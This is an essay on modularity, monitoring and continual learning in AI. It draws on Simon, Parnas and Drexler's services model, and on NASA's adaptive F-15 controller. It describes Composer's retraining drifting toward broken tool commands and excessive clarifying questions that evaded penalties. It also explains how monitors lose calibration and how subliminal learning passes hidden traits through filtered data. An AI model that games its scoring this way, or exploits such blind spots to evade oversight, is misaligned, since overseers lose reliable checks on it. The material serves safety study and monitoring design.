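# Modularity and monitoring in systems that keep learning while they run

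## What a module is, and how a system can change while it runs

A modular system is divided into parts, called modules, whose components interact strongly with each other and only weakly, through known connections, with the rest of the system. A boundary is the place where one module passes information to another. Engineers use modules so that they can check a large system by testing its parts one at a time, monitoring what crosses the boundaries, and inferring how the whole will behave. This inference assumes that the boundaries have not moved since the test, but a system that keeps learning after its release can move them.

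Composer, a programming model made by the company Cursor, is an example. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains the model on live use. Cursor puts a version into service, turns users' reactions into scores, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It then runs automatic tests and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. The pipeline included a filter that discarded examples in which Composer issued a malformed command to one of its tools, such as the one that reads files. The filter was reasonable by itself, but it meant that a broken command could never receive a bad score. On tasks the model usually failed, ordinary attempts were penalised and broken commands were not, so training pushed Composer towards issuing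 broken commands on those tasks. A data-cleaning rule in one part of the system had changed behaviour in another. Cursor's engineers fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

### Why separation makes testing possible

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic account of why people can study a complex system in pieces. Simon imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles, each with a thermometer. At first the temperatures vary widely. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a great deal. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

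In a table of heat flow rates, the entry r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. When the cubicles are listed room by room, the large rates all fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the table, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only through their overall temperature, not the state of any particular cubicle. Simon also concluded that once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the entire building.

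A small example shows how much the walls matter. Four cubicles stand in a row, two to a room, and heat passes between neighbouring cubicles at a rate of 1 per hour inside a room and 0.01 per hour through the wall between the rooms. Temperature differences inside a room shrink to about a third in half an hour, while the difference between the rooms takes about 100 hours to shrink as much, so one thermometer per room is enough. If a door is opened in the wall and the rate there rises to 1, the slowest-fading difference takes only about 1.7 hours. That is three or four times as long as the next slowest, compared with two hundred times before. The rooms no longer each have a temperature of their own for any stretch of time, so the two thermometers miss much of what is going on, even though both still work perfectly.

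Simon defined his groups by which parts interact with each other. Those parts are often, but not always, close together. His exceptions were nerve cells and telephone wires, which allow strong, specific interactions over long distances, and artificial neural networks are another exception.

Separation also makes testing faster. Simon illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Blind search takes about fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average falls to about five hundred, because each dial can be left alone once it is set. Testing a single module is like listening for a click, and the result is useful only as long as changes to other modules don't invalidate it.

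Simon was mostly explaining systems that already existed, whereas the computer scientist David Parnas asked how a designer should divide a system into modules. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a small indexing program, which forms every rotation of each line of text by moving words from the front to the end, then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional design has separate modules for reading, rotating, alphabetising and printing. All of them depend on how the text is laid out in the computer's memory, so a programmer who changes that layout has to change every module. In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the lines, and the others call it to get, for example, the third character of the second word of line five. A programmer can then change the layout by changing only the storage module.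 Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module hides some design decision from the others, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how it works inside.

Both ideas let an engineer test a part against everything that may reach it across its boundary and expect the result to hold after assembly. In a nearly decomposable system, the rest of the system has little influence on the part, and that influence arrives in summary form. Under information hiding, the part can depend on the rest only through a short list of guarantees.

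Parnas also observed that his two designs could be identical running programs after assembly. The modules exist in the descriptions people use to understand and change the program, and they may not be visible in the final code if the assembly is efficient. This matters for systems that learn because a training algorithm works on the running program, and the designer's description does not constrain it unless somebody builds the constraint in.

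### Two senses of modularity

In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) found no universally agreed definition of modularity across the fields that use the term. The properties they list under that name include limited interaction between modules and specialisation of modules by function, but a system can have one without the other.

A network is structurally modular if its connections are dense within groups and sparse between them, which network scientists can measure with numerical scores. It is functionally modular if disabling one part harms one ability and spares the others. A network can be structurally modular without being functionally modular. For example, two dense clusters joined by a few links may each do half the work of every task, so that disabling either one harms everything, or they may duplicate each other, so that disabling one harms nothing. A densely connected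 network can also be functionally modular, with the weights behind a single ability scattered throughout it. Finding that division requires switching weights off. Sun and Guyon describe a search of this type by Csordás and colleagues, who masked a trained network's weights to find the subsets responsible for individual classes.

Sparse connections give a supervisor a place to put a limit or a sensor, and knowing what each part does lets the supervisor interpret the sensor's readings.

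### How learning crosses a boundary

Consider a system with one input, x, and two outputs:

y1 = a·s·x

y2 = b·s·x

The parameter a serves only the first task, b serves only the second, and both tasks use s. All three start at 1. The first task now requires an output half as large again, and a training algorithm achieves this by moving s from 1 to 1.5. This corrects the first output but also increases the second by half. Comparing b before and after won't reveal the change, because b is the same. Repeating the disabling test won't reveal it either, because setting b to zero still removes the second output and leaves the first alone. So even when each task can fail without affecting the other, training on one may still change the other.

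How far the change spreads depends on which parameters the algorithm may adjust. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. If it can move both a and s, in small steps, the two rise together to about 1.22 (the square root of 1.5), and y2 grows by 22 per cent. Holding s fixed during training enforces the boundary between the tasks, so a rises to 1.5 and y2 does not change. The second task can also be repaired afterwards, but the repair depends on the new value of s. With s at 1.5, retraining the second task lowers b to two thirds, and both outputs are correct again. Restoring the old value of s would then cut y2 by a third.

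In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google called the general form of this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They had in mind models that predict something from many input signals. If the typical values of one signal shift, the model's use of all the others may shift too, whether engineers retrain it in batches or let it adapt continuously. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect, as can changing the learning settings or the choice of data. The slogan is too strong if taken literally, as the toy system with s held fixed shows. But with thousands or billions of shared parameters, an engineer usually cannot tell in advance which changes will stay local.

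Information hiding also becomes weaker. Parnas's modules rely on what an interface specifies, whereas a trained model fits whatever regularities its inputs contain, including ones the interface doesn't specify. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that learns to fit a calibration error in one of its input signals. When another team corrects the error without notice, the model's predictions may get worse. Engineers can keep a frozen copy of the old signal until they have vetted the new one, but the copy's data goes stale. They can also split the work among several models and combine the answers, but such combinations often succeed because the models make different mistakes. Improving one model can then make the combined result worse if its remaining mistakes are more like those of the other models. Systems may even become coupled with no connection in the code. When one model chooses the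 products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them, each affects the clicks that the other learns from.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are an extreme case according to Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, because training adjusts all their internal stages together against a single measure of error. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a model that began to mention goblins more often after its developer rewarded it for a "Nerdy" conversational personality. Schuler and colleagues would break systems up with checkpoints between learned components, which they call symbolic seams. Each seam would pass only data of a declared type, apply an explicit set of rules and record each decision. After changing one component, engineers would retest only that component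 and the checkpoints next to it. The proposal is an architectural outline, and the practical tools for it are still missing. A seam would also check only the declared interface, so it would not guarantee that all the reasoning that follows is sound.

### What can change in operation

A deployed system's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. The shortest-lived changes are in its activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing one input, and in its context, the text available to it. Both normally disappear when the session ends. Even so, Pacchiardi and colleagues report that current language models' abilities can decline over a long conversation, and that their safety behaviour can weaken enough for users to get around it.

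Written memory lasts longer. It includes the notes, documents and instructions that a system or its user saves for later sessions. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when a chatbot seems to remember someone, the model is generally consulting facts saved in a separate database, much as it would consult an attached file.

Weights differ from stored memory because nobody can read an individual lesson off them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that the owner of a harmful stored document can delete it, but there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A developer who has kept an earlier copy of the model can go back to it, but will lose everything else the model has learned since. Most changes to weights happen between uses, though in test-time training some weights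 change while the model is handling an input.

The last thing that can change is the code or architecture, meaning the program around a model, the tools it can call, the way several models connect, or the layout of the network itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues group this with changes to weights, but the two are worth separating because people can read code and compare two versions line by line. Changes to code can also do more damage to a boundary. Training the toy system can alter the value of s, but only a rewrite can make y1 depend on b or delete the monitor. This category overlaps with written memory, since a script that an agent saves and later runs is both code and memory.

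### What a monitor can watch

A monitor is a separate process that watches a system and raises an alarm. It can watch the system's inputs, internals, or outputs, or how the system changes. The toy system shows what each kind of monitor can be expected to catch.

Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the internal value s·x exceeds 10. Before training, inputs above 10 trigger it. After s has moved to 1.5, inputs above about 6.7 do. The same alarm now means something different, which is the basic difficulty for probes, the small classifiers that read a network's activations. An alarm on the input x keeps its meaning but cannot detect the change in s. Watching y2 would reveal the change, provided someone runs the second task after the update and knows the correct answer. A log of parameter changes shows the change in s immediately, but not whether it matters. To judge that, an engineer needs to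 know which outputs depend on s.

Pacchiardi and colleagues see the same weakness in current monitors for language models, because developers calibrate these monitors on the version of the model they release. If the model keeps learning after release, a monitor may raise alarms over inputs the model has learned to handle, or miss new kinds of failure.

Composer is an example of a problem that showed up in a trend. Part of its score came from the edits it made to users' code, and it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. Training therefore favoured asking the user a clarifying question over attempting a risky edit. Any one of those questions might have looked like good practice, so a monitor that judged each output separately would have been unlikely to flag them. The problem was visible in the share of edits, which would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor's engineers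 caught it through monitoring and changed the scoring. Sculley and colleagues had recommended a similar practice, tracking changes in a model's predictions separately for different slices of the data.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to retest a system after every change if it adapts often and differently for each user. They propose that developers instead run copies through many possible histories before release, to map how learning could change the system, and then forecast how each deployed copy will change. It is still an open question whether these forecasts can be accurate, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that there may be fundamental obstacles.

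### Fixed weights in late 2026

Most widely used AI models still keep their weights fixed between releases. In *Model IDs and versioning*, as it stood in late November 2026, Anthropic explicitly commits to keeping the weights behind each Claude model identifier unchanged and giving any updated version a new identifier. Anthropic can still change the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the procedure for choosing each output, and it warns that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. A customer who tests Claude is therefore testing fixed weights inside a system that may change, including some of its monitors.

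Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) write that learning within a conversation and through stored memory is already widespread, while changing weights in response to use is an area of active research. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* (September 2026), the typical deployed system accumulates logs and documents but is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

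Cursor is the exception, and it has done this with more than one product. It said that releasing a new version of Tab, its code-completion model, and collecting the data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours, which it described as fast for the industry. The commercial appeal is clear from a live comparison, in which retraining Composer this way raised the rate at which its edits stayed in users' code by 2.28 per cent and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent. Each version of Composer is a fixed model while it is in service, but a version may last only five hours, which leaves very little time to look for anything the automatic tests do not cover.

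## Drexler's proposal: fixed components, with learning done elsewhere

Cursor trains Composer in one process and runs it in another, and each version stays fixed until a new one replaces it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed building AI of any strength this way in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He described a large collection of services, whereas most researchers studying the dangers of advanced AI at the time imagined a single agent that learns, acts in the world and rewrites itself. Each service performs a task for a client, such as translating a document, designing a chip or criticising someone else's design, within limits on time and resources. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection could come to cover every task even if each member handled only one. Drexler called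 this model comprehensive AI services.

Drexler thought it unwise to assume that anyone would be able to read the inner workings of these services, and much of his argument is about what engineers could know and control even if no one could.

### Learning apart from performance

Intelligence can mean the ability to learn, as when we call a child intelligent, or the ability to perform tasks, as when we call an expert intelligent. Drexler argued that the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse the two because they go together in humans. But even a human expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two. A training algorithm sets the weights, engineers copy the result onto many machines, and the copies work without learning anything more. This is true even of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by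 scoring its actions, because the finished system runs without the scores.

A system can therefore stay fixed after release, which Drexler considered important for control. If using an ability always meant learning, every capable system would keep changing after it was tested, and the test results would go out of date. When all the learning happens on the developer's side, the results apply to every copy for as long as that version is in service.

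Fixed services can still improve from one release to the next. In Drexler's default approach, developers pool the data from many running copies, use it to train an upgraded version centrally, then test and release that version. He saw no need for self-modification even in AI that develops AI, because a program can build a better program without changing itself. Pooling also lets every copy benefit from what any copy encountered. Composer's training follows the same cycle, including the tests, but Composer still produced broken commands.

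Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long summary of the report in January 2019, accepted that learning and competence are distinct. But he objected that a system with an external memory can keep learning or planning while it runs, even without further training. Two years later he added that a system with a harmful plan could read, say, genetics textbooks until the plan was likely to work, rather than practise it where its developers could watch it fail. Drexler's partial answer was that memory in a digital system is a separate physical component, so engineers can stop the system from carrying what happened in one task into the next. Developers give up that protection when they let an agent keep notes between sessions.

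### Controlling a component from outside

Engineers who cannot interpret a network's internals may still know roughly what it contains. Drexler argued that information absent from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will be absent from its outputs. This is only approximate because a network can infer things its inputs don't state, but inference has limits. No system could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from physics data that contained no language. Drexler similarly argued that a system would reliably lack abilities far from its task, so a vision system would not prove theorems and a translation system would not steer a car.

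Limiting the information each component receives also limits the information available to the whole system. A component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, however the components encode their messages. Suppose that service B gets information about a company's customers only through service A, and that A never receives their medical records. An engineer can tell from the connections that B doesn't have the records either, without decoding any messages. This guarantee is more reliable than Parnas's information hiding, because a model cannot exploit a regularity in data it never received. But it depends on a complete list of what A received, including everything in its training data.

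Engineers can also limit what a component learns by training it with access to an efficient external resource, such as a good physical model. Pressure to economise should stop the component from developing its own equivalent. It then has to call the resource whenever it needs that ability, and a monitor can log the calls. Drexler thought this could allow "a kind of 'mind reading'". For example, a system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. If it called one for synthesising neurotoxins, a monitor could raise an alarm without understanding the system's reasoning. He also suggested training a second network to look for a particular kind of information in a component's internal representations, which is what a probe does, but he excluded representations that are opaque for adversarial reasons.

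The proposal relies on optimisation keeping components narrow. Drexler argued that optimising a system for a limited task constrains it, much as optimising a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers. He was responding to writers on AI risk, who had often treated powerful optimisation as a danger in itself because a system that searches harder for ways to reach a goal will find stranger ones. His argument requires the task to be limited in space, time and scope, and the developer to penalise the system for the resources it uses and for its side effects. An optimised component would then, he argued, have no spare time to plan for anything outside its task, such as world domination.

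The reasoning can be put in symbols, though the notation is not Drexler's. Let v be the amount an ability adds to a system's score on its task, c the resources the ability takes up, and λ the price the developer puts on resources. Optimisation keeps the ability only if

v > λ·c

An ability that is useless for the task has v = 0, so any positive price removes it. A developer who wants a narrower system can set λ above the market price of computing, as Drexler suggested. But the argument works only if v is zero, or close to it, for the abilities that cause concern.

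Drexler did not claim that any of these measures would be enough. He expected that some combinations of stable, well-optimised components would behave in ways nobody intended, and he thought developers would learn which designs to avoid.

### Whether the parts would stay separate

Shah doubted that the most capable systems would stay modular. He argued that for any given task, an opaque, well-integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services once it has enough data, computing power and capacity. His main evidence was the success of end-to-end training, in which a single process trains everything between the raw input and the final output. It had replaced hand-designed pipelines in computer vision and language processing and greatly improved performance, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. He also observed that people understand one another far better through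 intuition than through the explicit theories of psychology. Shah limited his claim to performance on the task, and agreed that a structured system would cope better with unfamiliar conditions.

As services become more integrated, the controls Drexler described would weaken, because engineers would find it harder to notice malicious behaviour and to tell what information a particular service lacks. Shah concluded that the safety benefits would no longer apply because the services would not be modular enough.

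Drexler answered him by email. End-to-end training fits a system to one relationship between an input and an output, such as the one between speech and its transcript. Broad ability involves many such relationships, and he thought it a mistake to suppose that one process could train them all "end to end". He expected broad ability to come from sets of well-focused competencies, which would be easier to train and could be reused for different tasks. He also expected few direct links between distant subjects, such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek, or particle physics and traffic planning. This applies Simon's idea of near decomposability to knowledge, and Drexler later cited Simon in support.

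Drexler believed that the sparseness was inherent in the tasks. Shah suspected that it reflected the limits of human minds, but said he did not know how to argue the point further. A participant in the online discussion suggested connecting the internal layers of two networks that do unrelated jobs, such as playing Mario and translating Greek, to see whether training strengthens the connections. Researchers have since used other methods to measure how modular networks become when nobody forces them to be.

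Another participant asked why the choice had to be so stark, since services could remain distinct and still train together. A text classifier, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translation system might all use a shared language model, which could be improved using the errors from each. Shah broadly agreed that there was a spectrum, but he expected the representation passed between the services to become more specialised and harder for people to interpret. The shared model would also act like the parameter s in the toy system, so a correction made for the translator could change the classifier. Drexler himself had listed joint fine-tuning and opaque numerical messages among the ways to integrate services. These methods may improve performance, but they make it harder to test each component separately.

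Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He objected to the requirement that people specify or even understand each module's role, not to modularity itself. He thought learned divisions of labour would probably work better than any that people could design. Without that requirement, he pointed out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the familiar ways. His own essay was an example of a task that is hard to divide, because writing it required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing and drew on a wide range of background knowledge.

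Ngo was also concerned about the overseer that would coordinate the services. To combine them for new and complex tasks, it would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to run plans over long periods, so the limits that make an ordinary service safe would be hard to apply to it. He expected Drexler to reply that the overseer could also consist of limited services, which would return the dispute to how well tasks divide. Shah had given an example of such a division, in which one service thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and another carries out the next step. He first said that this combination would not pursue dangerous intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, but when challenged he conceded that such goals could still appear in the plan. Separating the two services is still useful because a person or another service can read the plan before anyone acts on it. This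 helps only if someone reads it, and Ngo expected strong commercial pressure to take people out of the process.

### One model with many abilities

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay from 2023, argues that the report missed the importance of foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Its author had understood the report to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. One commenter on the essay went further, writing that AI was already moving towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

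Half of what Drexler said about the contents of a network does not hold for foundation models. He expected abilities far from a system's task to be reliably absent, yet the language models that translate documents also write programs and do mathematics. The inequality above explains why. When the training task is to predict text of every kind, almost any ability helps with some of the text, so v is rarely zero. Predicting text also avoids the difficulty Drexler raised about end-to-end training, because it puts very different relationships into one format, with text as both input and output. His principle that optimisation narrows a system may still hold for limited tasks, but developers got their most capable models by training on a task with almost no limits.

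Drexler's claim about information is still true, but it now rules out much less. A model cannot know a fact that is missing from its training data and inputs and that it cannot infer from them. When the training data covers much of the public internet, little of general interest is missing. The claim is most useful for private or recent facts, such as a company's records or the contents of another user's files, which an engineer can still keep from a model by controlling what enters its context.

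Outside resources have a similar limitation. Drexler described a component that had the resource during training and so never developed the ability itself. Giving a chemistry tool to a language model that has already learned chemistry does not remove the knowledge from its weights. The log of tool calls will show when the model used the tool, but the absence of a call no longer means that the model did no chemistry.

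Drexler reassessed the report in 2023. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models had shown how one general technology could provide many. They significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also thought general agents were likely to be developed despite their reduced value. But he thought the broad model fitted the facts quite well, because developers were adapting general models to particular roles through prompts and further training. On the control of opaque systems, he wrote only that current uses of language models were consistent with the report. That is too generous to the report's claim about missing abilities, because a prompt that assigns a model the role of translator leaves its other abilities in place.

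He also revised his view of optimisation. Developers did try to make language models smaller and cheaper, as he had predicted, but more capable models attracted more demand, so more copies ran, with more effects on the world and more unexpected consequences. He added that competition among AI systems could favour more agent-like behaviour.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025), Drexler admitted that he had not foreseen how strong and general language models would become. He now gave general models a role as coordinators that direct more specialised ones. His economic argument starts from the cost of training, which grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters would therefore pay for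 100 models of 50 billion, with ten times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models of 5 billion, with a hundred times as many.

This calculation overstates the benefit if every specialist has to learn the same grammar, arithmetic and common sense, because much of the added capacity would store duplicate knowledge. Drexler also named two obstacles that more computing power would not remove. Training a good specialist takes expertise in its field, which people in hospitals and engineering departments are more likely to have than AI companies, and directing many models is difficult. He expected AI assistance to reduce both difficulties. His best example was Biomni, a biomedical system developed at Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. His account of the speed of adoption across the industry relied on a passage generated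 by a language model, and he told readers not to cite its details as facts.

Many current systems have separate roles. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes designs with a planner, an executor and a reviewer that can check each other's work. These designs also take more time and computation, and can amplify inconsistencies when the agents disagree. The boundaries between roles are often weak. Schuler and colleagues note that the popular frameworks for chaining language model calls make the separate steps visible, but usually leave the rules for what may pass between them to prompts and improvised checks.

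The roles may also run on the same weights. The boundary between planner and reviewer can then still limit what information each receives, as Drexler wanted, but both have the same abilities and probably many of the same blind spots. Retraining the shared model can change both roles at once. Shah's 2021 restatement of his position fits these mixed systems fairly well. He expected people to use structured systems for the hardest tasks of any period. As data and computing power grew, integrated systems would take over those tasks, and people would use structured systems for harder ones. A boundary between two components might therefore last only until a single model could do the work of both.

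The separation of learning from competence has held up better than the rest of the proposal. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective, Drexler repeats that a frozen model is stable and that developers can keep to this pattern wherever it is useful. The widespread use of fixed weights supports him. But developers choose whether to follow this pattern, and they are moving away from it through the growth of stored memory and through frequent updates such as Cursor's five-hourly releases. He also writes that learning can be "auditable, filtered, and factored", but the evidence on filtering has become much less encouraging.

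### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output appears unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats it with variations. The experimenters instruct a model, called the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, and does so far more often than before the fine-tuning.

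The toy system with outputs y1 = a·s·x and y2 = b·s·x shows how this can happen. Training one copy, the teacher, to make y2 50 per cent larger also raises its y1 by 22 per cent, because both outputs use s. A student that starts with all three parameters at 1 then trains only on the teacher's values of y1. This raises its a and s to about 1.11 each, so its y2 grows by 11 per cent. The student has moved part of the way towards the teacher's behaviour on the second task without training on any examples of it. A filter that searched the data for values of y2 would find nothing to remove. If the student's two tasks had shared no parameters, its y2 would have stayed the same.

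The original theory generalises this. Let d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights it shares with the student, and let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about J·d. One small step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is |Jd|², which cannot be negative. So the step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves the distance between them roughly unchanged, whatever the inputs are about. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that this result covers one step from shared starting weights and does not guarantee the same alignment throughout a longer training run.

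*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more specific explanation for language models. The teacher's trait corresponds to a direction in its activations, and the student learns a similar direction because this helps it imitate the teacher's numbers. Schrodi and colleagues found that the signal is concentrated in the few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Hiding those positions during training mostly removes the effect, but finding them requires comparing the teacher with others.

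Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile product of low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the transfer was strongest when the addition was medium-sized and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that accompanied the training data. One student, trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves, its teacher's favourite, in 97.9 per cent of answers under the same instructions. Under the default instructions for its model family, it mentioned them in 0.9 per cent, below the 8.9 per cent baseline. This sensitivity makes the channel unreliable for anyone trying to use it, but a tester who used the default instructions would have missed the student's preference for wolves.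 Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, but OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover those results.

Later experiments suggest that, contrary to the early evidence, the effect can occur when the teacher and student come from different starting models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that did not share starting weights, and found that they need not share training data, size or architecture either. Developers may still reduce the risk by using a student from another model family, but they cannot count on this to prevent transfer.

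Skills, like preferences, can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher on a task that required four numbers as its answer, had it produce 250,000 continuations of word sequences and 10,000 answers to general instructions, and filtered out digits and words connected with the task. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token picked up some of the skill, and all its answers had the correct format. A student that saw only the text did worse than if it had always guessed the mean, with an average error of 5.88 compared with the teacher's 1.05. Developers can therefore limit the transfer of skills by passing on text instead of probabilities, though preferences have passed through text alone.

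These results are consistent with Drexler's claim that a component cannot transfer information it does not have, because the teachers had the traits. But they show that an engineer cannot tell what a component is transferring by reading its messages, at least when the receiver learns from them. Every student in these experiments had its weights updated, so the results do not show that two fixed models would acquire each other's traits by exchanging numbers. Drexler's separation of learning from use therefore still offers some protection while services are running. His design is vulnerable in the development centre, where engineers pool data from many copies to train the next version.

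As a result, one of Drexler's suggestions looks considerably weaker. He thought that even if research produced an opaque and troublesome agent, developers could extract its skills into compact systems without its dangerous information and goals. The usual way to do this is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, and this is the setting in which subliminal learning occurs. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) gives the example of a politically biased model that writes code or mathematical solutions for its successors to train on. The successors could inherit the bias even though nothing in the code or solutions expressed it.

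The same paper proposes a method for detecting and preventing the transfer without knowing in advance which trait to look for. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines changes to the training process, mainly a penalty that keeps the student's predictions close to those of the model it started from. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) looks for the trait by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions that stand for particular words in the original model. This method requires the original model but not the training data, so a developer who uses it has to keep a fixed copy of the model from before the update.

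## NASA's F-15: a neural network that learned in flight

Drexler's separation of learning from use works when developers can gather the relevant experience before they release a system. But nobody can train a controller in advance for every way an aircraft might break, and a pilot whose tail surface jams in flight cannot wait for the next release. In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tried letting the controller learn in the air. Its engineers gave a piloted F-15 a neural network whose weights changed during flight and whose output helped to move the control surfaces. They also built a strict boundary around the network, so the programme shows how well a boundary can contain a component when nobody knows exactly what it will learn.

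### Two generations

The programme produced two different designs. In the first generation, the network learned a description of the aircraft. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues explain in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* that a network trained before the flight supplied the expected aerodynamic coefficients, such as how strongly the nose pitches when a control surface moves. A separate program estimated the same coefficients from flight data, and a second network learned the differences between the expected and estimated values during the flight. The controller calculated its settings from the corrected description. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, a set of slides by the project's chief engineer, calls this indirect adaptation, although a NASA fact sheet calls the same design "direct adaptive".

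Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues describe the second generation, in which a network adds a correction directly to the controller's commands and adjusts the correction for as long as the aircraft fails to respond as intended. This design needs no estimate of the coefficients and no information about what has broken. NASA began flying it in early 2006. All the flight results below come from this second generation, but researchers developed some of the monitors for the first.

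### How the second-generation controller worked

When the pilot moves the stick, a reference model converts the movement into a desired rate of rotation. This model is a short equation describing how an aircraft that is pleasant to fly would respond. The controller subtracts the measured rate from the desired one to get the tracking error. Conventional feedback adds one correction proportional to the error and another proportional to its running total. The network adds its own correction, and the result is a commanded acceleration.

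The last step, called dynamic inversion, finds the control surface positions that should produce that acceleration. If x stands for the aircraft's motion, x′ for its rate of change and u for the surface positions, a simplified model of the aircraft is

x′ = Ax + Bu

and the controller solves it backwards:

u = B⁻¹(x′ − Ax)

A describes how the aircraft moves by itself, and B describes how it responds to its control surfaces. A jammed surface changes the real B, and damage to the airframe changes the real A, but the controller's copies don't change. Conventional feedback can correct for modest mismatches, and the network is meant to handle large ones.

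It was really three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, with 23 weights in all. Each one multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. The inputs include the commands, the errors and a constant. The pitch network also receives the roll and yaw commands, so that it can learn to cancel any pitching they cause. Eighty times a second, a learning rule changes each weight by

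ΔW = −G (E·b + L·|E|·W) dt

where W is the weight, b is its input, E combines the tracking error with its running total, G is the learning rate, L is a damping constant and dt is the length of the step. (The minus sign is there because the controller subtracts the network's output.) The first term moves the weight in proportion to the error and to whatever input was present at the time. The second pulls the weight back towards zero. The two cancel when the weight's size reaches b/L, so with b = 1 and L = 0.5 a weight stops growing at 2 however long the error lasts, provided the steps are small.

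*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes two further restraints. Fixed limits capped the size of each weight. The learning rule also ignored errors inside a dead zone, which the engineers set at 120 per cent of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. The dead zone stopped the network from constantly adapting to small errors, and it mattered a great deal in flight.

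### The boundary around the network

The network ran on a single research computer, separate from the four redundant channels that ran the main flight control software. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, explain that using one computer kept the hardware and software simple but left nothing to check its output against. The engineers therefore assumed that the network's signal could jump to an extreme value at any time and stay there, which they called a hardover. They put the safety monitors in the flight control computers, separate from the network.

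One monitor checked whether the aircraft stayed within a set range of conditions, such as an angle of attack between −4 and 12 degrees. If it didn't, the flight computers disengaged the network and went back to conventional control. This was too slow in a simulated pitch hardover, where the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. The pilots had asked for a change of no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways when the network disengaged. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never triggered because the sideways acceleration did not reach the set limit.

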